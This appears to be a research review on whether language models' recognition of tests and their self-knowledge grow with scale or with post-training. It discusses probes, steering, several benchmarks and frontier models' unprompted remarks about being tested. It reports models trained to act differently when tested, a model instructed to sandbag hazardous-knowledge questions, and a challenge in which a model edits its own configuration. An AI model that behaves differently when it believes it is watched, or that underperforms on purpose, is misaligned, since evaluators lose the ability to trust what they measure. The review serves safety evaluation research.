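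The prompt can also matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that removing instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated test awareness even in capable models. Most of the models in that study rarely mentioned tests anyway, so the result may not hold for models that often do.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to behave differently in tests. When a prompt looked like a test, the models learned to add more type hints, which are labels in code showing what kind of data it handles. The researchers then replaced any reasoning that mentioned a test. Their main model still had a 7.0% gap in its use of type hints, while a smaller model from another family had a 65.3% gap. A small model can therefore learn to act on signs of a test, at least when it is trained to and the response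 is simple.

### What divides the two views

If training and setting matter more than scale, models of equal size should differ widely, and a small model should match a much larger one after targeted training. The same model should behave very differently when its instructions or audience change. Heidari and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. Three models with 31 to 32 billion parameters showed verbal signs of test awareness in 1.3%, 5.3% and 6.1% of replies, while one with 49 billion did so in 0.17%. These differences show that size alone is a poor guide to test awareness, but they don't show how size would affect it if all four models had received the same post-training.

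Two cruxes separate the views. One is whether scale has an effect when researchers hold training constant. The other is whether that effect is large beside the effect of training. A simple model of a persuasion score makes the difference clear:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + t

Here a is a constant, b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and t is the contribution of training and setting. If b is zero when t stays the same, the first view is wrong about that ability. If b is positive, the question is whether differences in scale affect the score more than realistic differences in t.

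Whether post-training or scale matters more can depend on which models one compares. Hackenburg and colleagues found an overall trend of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, and a 3.14 pp difference between their two versions of GPT-4o. On that trend, it would take nearly a hundredfold increase in compute to equal the difference. A ten-thousandfold increase, close to the range of models in the study, would add about 6.4 pp, or twice the difference. Post-training could therefore matter more to a company trying to improve its best model, while scale explains more of the gap between that model and a very small one.

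The formula also assumes that training adds the same amount at every model size. If larger models gain more from the same training, the effect of training depends partly on scale, and the improvement can't be credited entirely to either one. To test this, researchers would need to give models of several sizes the same targeted training and compare their gains.

The case for training and setting would fail for a given ability if larger models kept a wide lead after all models had received the same training, and targeted training could not close the gap. For self-knowledge, the case would be in doubt if large models could reliably work out facts that developers had withheld and small models could not. The argument from limits on influence would need a different test, with models of different strengths trying to change votes shortly before a general election. If the stronger models succeeded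 where weaker models and human campaigners failed, listeners' resistance would not be the fixed barrier that the argument depends on.

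## Whether stronger models know more about themselves

An obvious way to study a model's self-knowledge is to ask it about itself. In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared how models of different sizes answered questions about themselves and their attitudes. Researchers can easily repeat this comparison at many sizes, but the results are hard to interpret. A larger model may give a different answer only because it is better at producing the answer that its training makes likely. Its answer may also be equally true of every other chatbot, for example that it is a language model and has no body.

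*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. It also estimates how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. The researchers measure how often a model behaves in certain ways, then check how well the average behaviour of other models predicts those rates. The share of the model's behaviour that is specific to it is at most

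1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is about 21%. A model could then predict most of its own behaviour just by describing AI models in general. The estimate depends on which other models the researchers include, and some of the remaining 21% may be behaviour that no model could report on.

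Better tests use questions with known answers, or tasks that a model can complete only by using facts about itself.

### Questions with known answers

Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. Li and colleagues reuse several of its tasks in AwarenessBench and explain how those tasks work.

One task checks whether a model answers personal questions as if it were human, an easy mistake for a program trained on human writing. A sample question is "Do you need to eat three meals a day to live?" Another task, about what a model can influence, includes the question of whether it can use the present conversation to change how it responds in future. A plain language model can't, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. The answer is less clear for an assistant that keeps notes on past conversations, so the right answer can depend on the product as well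 as the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing models may need a different answer key for some questions.

Two further tasks test whether a model recognises its own writing. The model first continues a text from its opening 128 characters, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. In one task, the model has to say which of the two writers it is. In the other, it sees one pair of texts and then matches two new texts to the same two writers. A reader could do the second task by comparing styles, without having written either text, so the first is a better test of self-knowledge. But a model might pass the first task by recognising typical AI writing, since the other writer is always human.

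The dataset also measures how well models identify whether a piece of text comes from training, a test or real use. Manek uses it to study how models represent that distinction internally.

The 18 models that Li and colleagues tested averaged about 81% on the questions about human traits and influence, which is 62% better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had told the models that "you" meant the AI and not a human user, which revealed part of what the questions test.

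*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found a moderate correlation between scores on their dataset and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The review cites this as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. But even a perfect measure of self-knowledge would correlate with MMLU if self-knowledge comes with general capability. A correlation near zero would have been evidence against the idea that the two are linked, and a nearly perfect one would have made the dataset redundant. The moderate correlation suggests that general ability helps and that something else also affects scores, but it doesn't show what.

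The review's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that studies in this area mix up several abilities, including calibration (having the right amount of confidence), memory of benchmark questions, consistent behaviour and a real model of oneself. A model that has seen a public dataset in training can score well on it from memory alone.

### Using facts about the set-up

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed eleven challenges that are harder to pass from memory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the challenges test whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular setting and act on its conclusions. In the "max tokens" challenge, a configuration file severely limits how much the model can write at a time, but the task needs a longer output. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit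 and edits its own configuration, so it has to find out how it has been set up as well as know that it is a language model.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved three of the eleven challenges. Overall, it did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, with clear gains on two challenges. It improved more on some machine learning research tasks, roughly doubling the earlier models' scores on two of them. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published three months later, reports a success rate of almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including "max tokens", and inconsistent performance on the others.

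Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on general reasoning benchmarks, which fits the view that situational awareness comes with capability. But the jump is weak evidence about model size, because Google DeepMind based the new model on Gemini 3 Pro. The company also ran the newer tests in Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason longer before answering. Further training, the extra reasoning, or both could have caused the improvement.

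A model can fail a challenge even when it understands its situation. One challenge has the model solve problems with a faulty calculator. Google DeepMind quotes a passage in which Gemini 3 Pro notices that the tool may be broken, then reasons that "in these environments" one usually sticks to the tool provided, because a later check might depend on it. The model had recognised the fault and was guessing what the grader wanted. A model trained to leave its own settings alone might also fail the "max tokens" challenge out of caution. The challenges therefore measure a mixture of what models can work out and what they are willing to do about it.

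*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* considers these challenges well designed and treats the failures that Phuong and colleagues observed as evidence against strong claims of situational awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results weaken that argument, since at least three of the failures were overcome in less than a year.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, now includes a single capability level covering both stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of the framework's levels. A model could miss the joint level because it lacks stealth, so this result does not show that either model had low situational awareness. The results also predate Gemini 4.

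### AwarenessBench

AwarenessBench covers many more abilities than the other two tests, with 14,381 samples across four dimensions and 15 functions. Li and colleagues use "awareness" to mean the ability to process and use information about something, and do not claim that the models are conscious.

| Dimension | Function | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Meta-monitoring | List the facts it used to solve a problem, leaving out irrelevant ones |
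| | Meta-evaluation | Give a level of confidence that matches its accuracy |
| | Meta-reporting | Rate itself on a questionnaire designed for people |
| Self-awareness | Knowledge boundary | Say whether it can answer a hard question |
| | Minimal self | Recognise what an AI cannot do or experience |
| | Self-recognition | Identify its own writing |
| | Self-image | Answer questions about its preferences consistently |
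| Social awareness | Theory of mind | Work out what people believe and want |
| | Pragmatic reasoning | Infer what a speaker means but does not say |
| | Cultural norms | Judge whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country |
| | Social cue recognition | Infer how someone feels or appears in a short story |
| Situational awareness | Causal inference | Work out causes and effects in a passage |
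| | Misuse understanding | Recognise when someone is misusing it |
| | Dynamic planning | Plan a series of moves to reach a goal |
| | Stage judgement | Say whether a text comes from training, testing or use |

Each function has a score from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged these scores within each dimension, then averaged the four dimension scores to get an overall score. They tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier.

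Overall scores ran from 45.8 to 66.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and was the only model above 50 on every function. DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and GPT-5 Thinking (63.6) also did well, while older or smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-8B generally did worse. Li and colleagues conclude that awareness tends to improve with more parameters and more advanced designs. The comparison supports only the looser claim that newer and generally better models score higher, because the models also differ in training and many developers do not publish parameter counts.

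The researchers also find that progress is uneven, but part of the unevenness comes from reporting gains as a percentage of the guessing score. They describe the average improvement over guessing as large for theory of mind (161%) and modest for minimal self (62%). Yet the average model got about 81% of the minimal self questions right and only about 50% of the theory of mind questions, where guessing gives 19.1%. The 50% score doesn't show that models are poor at theory of mind, because the researchers had removed every question that GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-72B all answered correctly. They filtered the pragmatic reasoning questions in the same way.

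To compare the models with people, Li and colleagues gave a smaller set of 153 questions to 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. On the same questions, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. With only 12 engineers in the sample, the best model's 0.1-point lead over them is effectively a tie.

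Models fell furthest behind people on self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring human group was 50.6% ahead of the median model. That figure is based on little human data. People did not answer the minimal self or self-image questions because those questions do not suit humans, and the researchers set the human score for self-recognition at 100% after a pilot test. Knowledge boundary was the only self-awareness function they fully measured in people.

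The paper reports that the median model was 26.9% ahead of the best human group on social awareness, but also that it beat people on only one function, stage judgement, which is not social. These results seem to conflict, so the human comparison is weak evidence about any single dimension.

### Do some kinds of self-knowledge get worse?

Two functions, meta-monitoring and self-image, correlated negatively with the overall score. This is surprising because each is part of that score and should tend to rise with it. Li and colleagues infer that current training leaves models weak at monitoring their own thinking and forming a stable picture of themselves.

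Both results may have simpler explanations. The researchers scored meta-monitoring only on problems that the model had solved, so a stronger model may have had to account for harder problems that a weaker one had not solved. For self-image, they asked each question, such as which ice cream flavour the model liked best, ten times and added up the squared share of each answer. Ten answers of vanilla give a score of 1, while five of vanilla and five of chocolate give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A model has never tasted ice cream, so this question has no correct answer. The score measures consistency, which also depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the model's answers.

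The knowledge boundary score measures how often a model correctly predicts whether it will get a question right. This score could fall as models improve, even if their self-knowledge stayed the same. Suppose a weak model answers 20% of the questions correctly and always predicts that it will fail. Its predictions are right 80% of the time. If a stronger model answers 60% correctly and always predicts that it will succeed, its predictions are right only 60% of the time. The weaker model scores higher, although neither can tell which questions it knows.

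Meta-reporting has the opposite weakness, since a model can score well by rating itself highly. These four functions make up more than half of the metacognition and self-awareness dimensions, so a low average there is not strong evidence that self-knowledge lags behind other abilities.

### Why equally strong models can differ

Li and colleagues also conclude that awareness is distinct from general language ability and reasoning. They compare models' awareness scores with their results on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences between replies, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which had almost the same Chatbot Arena rating but very different awareness scores.

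The paper gives the difference as 24.2, which cannot be in points because the best and worst of all 18 models are only 20.3 points apart. If it is a percentage, Qwen3-235B was about 12 to 16 points behind. That is still a large gap, but the researchers chose this pair because it had the largest one.

This does not contradict their finding that stronger models do better. Suppose the correlation between general ability and awareness is 0.7, an invented but plausible figure. The standard deviation of the overall awareness score across the 18 models is 6.5 points. Among models with equal general ability, it would then be

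6.5 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 4.6 points.

Two equally capable models would differ by about 5 points on average, and a few pairs would differ by much more. General ability would still be a good guide for comparing a weak model with a strong one, but a poor guide for comparing two leading models, because their general scores are close and the remaining differences determine their order.

Those remaining differences could come from post-training, as people who stress developers' choices would expect. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, train their models differently. But random variation and flaws in the measures would also produce differences, so we can't tell from the gap between the two models how much training contributed. The correlation is also ambiguous, because planning and causal inference make up half of the situational dimension. Better reasoning can therefore raise a model's score even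 if the model knows no more about its own circumstances.

### Observing internal states

A model can learn from its training text that AI systems do not eat, but that text could not describe what happens inside the model as it answers a particular question. To report that accurately, the model would need introspection, meaning access to its own internal states.

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by changing its internal activity and asking it to report what changed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added the activity pattern for writing in capital letters while a model processed a simple request. Because researchers choose the pattern, they know what a correct report would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used such tests and found that models can answer questions about their internal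 states accurately in some circumstances.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used a similar method on six small models and reports that introspection improves with size. When models from Google's Gemma 4 family compared the strength of added patterns for complex concepts, the version with about 2 billion parameters was right about 85% of the time, the 4-billion version about 90%, and the 26-billion version about 95%. The largest model uses only 4 billion of its parameters at a time, so the last gain came with more total parameters but few more in use at once. This is more direct evidence about scale than AwarenessBench offers, because the models come from one family. But it covers only a narrow skill, and three sizes are too few to establish how the trend continues.

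*Looking Inward* showed that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) adds evidence that leading models have some privileged knowledge of how they will behave, and that this knowledge emerges from standard training without specific training in introspection, which supports the by-product view. But the paper also found that performance does not carry over easily from one model or task to another, which is hard to reconcile with a single faculty of self-knowledge that grows with capability.

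Some results are negative. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. They compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences, a more direct measure of what a model has learned about the language. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In other experiments the survey reviews, researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

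The evidence suggests that models' knowledge of what AI systems are and can do rises most clearly with general capability, as one would expect, since models can learn these facts from text. Models have also become better at working out and using details of a particular set-up, though suddenly and only on some challenges. Among small models, larger ones do better at simple forms of introspection. Models' ability to know the limits of their knowledge and to explain their own reasoning has not improved as clearly. Better scores on questions about being an AI are therefore a poor reason to trust a model's account of why it gave an answer.

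## Whether larger models are better at recognising tests

Asking a model is the simplest way to find out whether it recognises tests, but the question itself may make the conversation look like a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking in a model's internal activity for a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Other researchers then applied their method to models of different sizes. One group reported that the signal grows predictably with size, but a later study found that it rises and falls with size in one model family and falls steadily in another.

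### How researchers build the probe

Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They built a probe from about 200 pairs of short exchanges, and later studies reused it. Both exchanges in a pair ask the same question, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, but one ends with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". "Yes" is option A in about half of the pairs and option B in the rest, so the letter alone should not distinguish the "yes" exchanges from the "no" exchanges.

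The researchers recorded the model's activity at each layer as it processed the answer. For each layer, they subtracted the average activity for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, then scaled the difference to a length of 1 to get a direction. For example, if a layer's activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for "yes" and (1, 5) for "no", the difference would be (3, −4). This has a length of 5, so the direction would be (0.6, −0.8).

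To score a new prompt, which doesn't have to mention tests, the researchers multiplied the activity at each word fragment by the direction, number by number, and added the products. They then averaged these sums. For example, if the direction is (0.6, −0.8) and a prompt has two fragments with activity of (5, 0) and (5, 5), the fragments score 3 and −1, and the prompt scores 1.

Finally, they scored prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some from tests and some from real use, and calculated the probe's AUROC at each of the model's 80 layers. The best layer reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction. Ranking the prompts by length gave 0.584 and counting special characters gave 0.598, so the probe picked up more than these simple cues. However, they chose the best layer by its score on this same dataset, which somewhat inflates the 0.816. The probe also labelled some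 real users' maths questions as tests, apparently because they looked like benchmark problems.

### The reported power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models, which they describe as coming from four families and having 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They took the best layer of each model and reported that the signal follows a power law:

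signal = k × (number of parameters)^α

where k and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. They also concluded that size matters more than model family, which would support the view that test recognition comes with scale.

The paper gives no value for k or α, and no margin of error. Its main plot shows a smoothed trend line, which does not establish that a power law fits better than other curves. No power law could hold at every model size, because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

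The data are also limited. The paper names ten models: five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Meta's Llama 3.1 and one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The total of 15 may include Qwen 2.5 models that the researchers tested but left out of their main analysis. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a scaling curve, and its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, was an outlier whose signal peaked at layer 3, unlike the rest of the family.

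Leaving out Qwen is a more serious problem. Chaudhary and colleagues justified it by citing unusual patterns across Qwen's layers and other researchers' evidence that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. But they also report in their appendix that Qwen's signal did not grow with model size as they had expected. Dropping a model family after seeing that it doesn't fit makes the remaining trend look more general than it is. In the abstract of a post about the study, Chaudhary and colleagues name Qwen and Llama as the families they set out to examine. They kept the largest Gemma 3 model, although they noted that its early peak resembled that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

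Their measure can also exaggerate growth, because it uses the distance of AUROC from 0.5 and so treats a score of 0.2 as equal to 0.8. This is defensible, since a reversed ranking still separates the two groups, but it affects how trends are measured. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) gives scores for every layer of six small models. The best layer scored 0.70 in Phi-3-Mini and 0.73 in the larger Phi-3-Medium, a gain of 0.03. But three layers of Phi-3-Medium scored 0.22. Counting those, the distance from 0.5 grows from 0.20 to 0.28, a gain of 0.08.

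Scores can also jump between neighbouring layers. In the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, layers 12 to 15 scored 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72. A single layer usually changes the activity only a little, so jumps this large suggest that the best score depends partly on luck. Larger models tend to have more layers, and so more chances for one to score well by luck. If the layers were independent and carried no information, the best of 25 layers would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 on a set of 400 prompts, and the best of 80 by about 0.08. The advantage of having more layers is therefore too small to explain the rise from 0.61 to 0.79 that Singh and Chaudhary found between Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters.

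### More sizes within each family

Manek repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, with essentially the same training pairs and 400 prompts from the same dataset. Manek also asked each model to say in one word whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real deployment. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the table, a depth near 0 means the best layer is close to the start of the model, and a depth of 1 means it is the last layer.

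| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
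| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

Neither Qwen nor Gemma shows the steady rise that a power law predicts. By a standard formula, an AUROC near 0.75 from 400 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.05, so Qwen's fall from 0.792 to 0.690 and Gemma's overall decline are probably more than sampling noise. The difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be noise.

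Qwen should be excluded if it had memorised the test prompts, so Manek checked for this in two ways. First, Manek gave each model the first 60% of a question and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, all 11 models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and Qwen did not stand out. Second, Manek compared how well each model predicted the test prompts and similar questions from the same dataset. Memorised text should be easier to predict, but every model predicted the test prompts less well. The comparison questions partly overlapped with the test prompts, and neither check can show whether a model was trained on text about AI testing in general. Still, both checks are more relevant than the evidence used to exclude Qwen, which Manek notes came from mathematics benchmarks.

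In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer also moved from near the end of small models towards the start of the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and so have it available sooner. A simpler explanation is that the early peaks may reflect vocabulary rather than any idea of being tested. The best layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is the first, by the paper's numbering, and Manek recorded activity just before each layer, so the probe there would have used representations of separate word fragments without their context.

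Manek's measure also has a weakness, because it takes the highest AUROC and ignores layers that score far below 0.5. Manek warns that the sign of a probe's score has no clear meaning, since the probe is derived from activity at the answer but applied to the average over a whole prompt. If either sign is acceptable, layers far below 0.5 should count, because they separate the prompts with the sign reversed. The largest Gemma 2 model might have such a layer that separates the prompts better than its AUROC of 0.586 suggests.

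### What happens when other researchers test the same models

Manek used the same test data as Chaudhary's group, but their main analyses have no model in common. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are different generations with different training, so both results could be correct. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison possible in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They studied 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and probed most of them by Nguyen and colleagues' method. For the Gemma models, they also used prompts that separate purpose from layout.

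| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC before instruction tuning | AUROC after instruction tuning | After tuning, with layout controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.631 |
| | 9 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 0.761 | 0.680 | 0.745 |
| | 4 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| | 12 | 0.696 | 0.810 | 0.728 |

After instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, the signal in Gemma 3 rises with model size, much as Singh and Chaudhary found. This supports the original claim, at least for one family up to 12 billion parameters. But the signal does not rise with size before instruction tuning, so size alone does not produce the increase.

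The decline Manek found in Gemma 2 is less well supported. Nayan and colleagues found that scores rose slightly from 2 to 9 billion parameters after instruction tuning and rose more before it, though they did not probe the 27-billion model, which had Manek's lowest score. The two studies' scores for the same sizes after tuning differ by 0.05 to 0.07, possibly because of small differences in how they applied the method. Singh and Chaudhary found that recording activity at a fixed position often captured meaningless padding instead of the answer. In the 2025 study, changing GPT-OSS-20B's conversation template substantially lowered its score.

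Nayan and colleagues do support Manek's broader objection to a single law for all families. Their Qwen3 scores range from 0.68 to 0.78 and don't rise steadily with model size. In both studies, the strongest signal comes from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one of the smallest models tested. The evidence therefore fits scores rising with size within some families better than it fits a general power law.

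### Recognising a test or recognising its layout

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* checked whether probes respond only to the layout of tests by rewriting real users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured maths problems. A probe trained on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chats labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting the requests in formal academic language without a rigid layout had almost no effect, so the probe responded more to structure than to tone.

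The study then trained a probe on both kinds of prompt in both layouts. This probe labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests, which suggests that the model represents more than layout. But each kind of prompt came from its own source, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The study also covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and its probes did not use the "yes" and "no" pairs.

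Nayan and colleagues' last column is more relevant to the dispute about size because it reports results for the original kind of probe on prompts with layout controlled. Gemma 3's AUROC no longer rises with size, but falls from 0.745 to 0.673 and then recovers to 0.728. Three sizes are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that much of the apparent growth with size comes from the probe more closely matching the look of benchmark questions.

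Singh and Chaudhary report that the reasons models give change with size. They asked models whether prompts came from tests and why, then used a larger model to sort the explanations. In models below 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited layout or artificial-looking details, such as invented names. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and for Phi-3-Medium, this fell to between 60% and 66%, while about a third of the explanations cited the prompt's purpose or a known benchmark. Larger models may use better clues, but they may also just be better at writing plausible explanations, which need not describe how they reached their answers.

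### The gap between internal signals and stated answers

A model may represent the difference between tests and real use without reporting it. Manek's probe scored 0.792 on the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but the model was right only 47.5% of the time when asked. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the strongest internal signal, but it gave usable answers to only 60% of the questions, and about half of those answers were right. In Nayan and colleagues' study, probe scores were almost unrelated to how well models identified tests when asked (a rank correlation of −0.11).

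Part of this gap comes from how researchers measure it. They use the correct labels to pick the probe's best layer from dozens, while the model gets one attempt at one wording of the question. Small models also struggle to follow instructions. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it misunderstood the task or did not connect the information the probe found to the question, without hiding anything.

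The accuracy of models' stated answers also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Nayan and colleagues reworded the prompts, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A probe they trained on labelled examples of test and real prompts scored at least 0.98 on the same rewordings. On the original prompts it scored 0.996, compared with about 0.71 for the probe built from "yes" and "no" answers.

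A model with 9 billion parameters therefore already contained nearly all the information needed to separate these prompts, though some of it may concern layout or topic. A larger model could hardly contain more. If the simpler probe scores higher on a larger model, this may just be because the distinction aligns more closely with the "yes" and "no" direction.

### Whether the model uses the signal

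To test whether a model uses the signal that a probe detects, researchers can "steer" the model by adding the probe's direction to its internal activity as it works. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%. The model could evidently respond to information about its situation, but the probe's direction played little part in that response.

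Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at once. This lowered the AUROC of its stated judgements from 0.676 to 0.552, while steering in a random direction gave 0.685. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.601, but a random direction lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. The experiment is therefore only partial evidence that the model relies on this signal.

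Other results are mixed too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to open models' written reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. A stronger internal signal in a larger model would not by itself mean that the model behaves less naturally in tests.

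### How much size helps when models are asked

Nayan and colleagues also had all 37 models judge 500 chat transcripts. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance, and the best, Qwen3 with 14 billion, reached an AUROC of 0.714. Human annotators in an earlier study reached 0.819. The score rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, so size seems to help a little.

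Instruction tuning helped more, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 at the same size. On the overall trend, a gain of 0.17 would take roughly 270 times as many parameters. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering changed their scores by less than 0.015. Among these models, post-training explains differences in test recognition better than size does. This favours the view that developers' choices matter more, although supporters of the by-product view also expect general post-training to improve the ability.

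Even the modest benefit of size may depend on layout. With layout controlled, the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had the best score, 0.622. Gemma 2 with 9 billion fell from 0.676 to 0.508, no better than guessing. Larger models were better at judging ordinary transcripts, but the scores with layout controlled give little reason to think they understood better what makes something a test.

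All these models are much smaller than the leading ones. Manek's largest has 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the 2025 study has 70 billion. The older proprietary models GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.760 and 0.789 on the same kind of transcripts, higher than every open model that Nayan and colleagues tested, but the developers do not publish the sizes of these two models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes internal signs of test recognition that developers have found in newer models, but measuring these signs in one model cannot show how they change with scale.

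## How often the newest models recognise tests

Outside researchers can't probe the internal activity of the strongest models, so they mostly ask the models whether a conversation is a test or count how often the models mention tests unprompted. Newer models from the same developer are better at telling whether a conversation is a test when asked. The rate of unprompted remarks goes up and down from one model to the next.

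### Asking models to pick out tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

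The result depends partly on the wording of the question. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set like this can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They assembled 20 questions and used a fifth of their transcripts to find the best combination of up to five for each model. Most of the questions are directly about testing, but a few are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions that the model answers with "test".

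Luck can't explain much of the winning combination's performance, even though it was picked from 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions out of 20. On transcripts not used to choose it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 0.91 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.90.

On the full set of 746 transcripts, the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87. OpenAI's oldest model scored 0.78 and its newest 0.83. Anthropic's models ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6, but Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so the gap reflects size as well as release date. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These scores can't be compared with the 0.83 from 2025, because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

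Style affects the scores too. When six models judged real conversations, all six rated those with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference because every conversation was real.

It is also unclear what counts as recognising a test, because a model's answer can reasonably depend on which question it is asked. GPT-5.4 was asked about conversations from GDPval, a benchmark made of realistic professional work. It almost never said that the motive for a conversation was to measure performance, but it usually said that the same conversation came from a test.

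### Unprompted remarks about tests

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted an odd passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A year later, such remarks were common enough to interfere with safety testing. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some of Apollo's tests.

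*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Anthropic reported that the model's verbalized awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to reflect what it would do in a real case.

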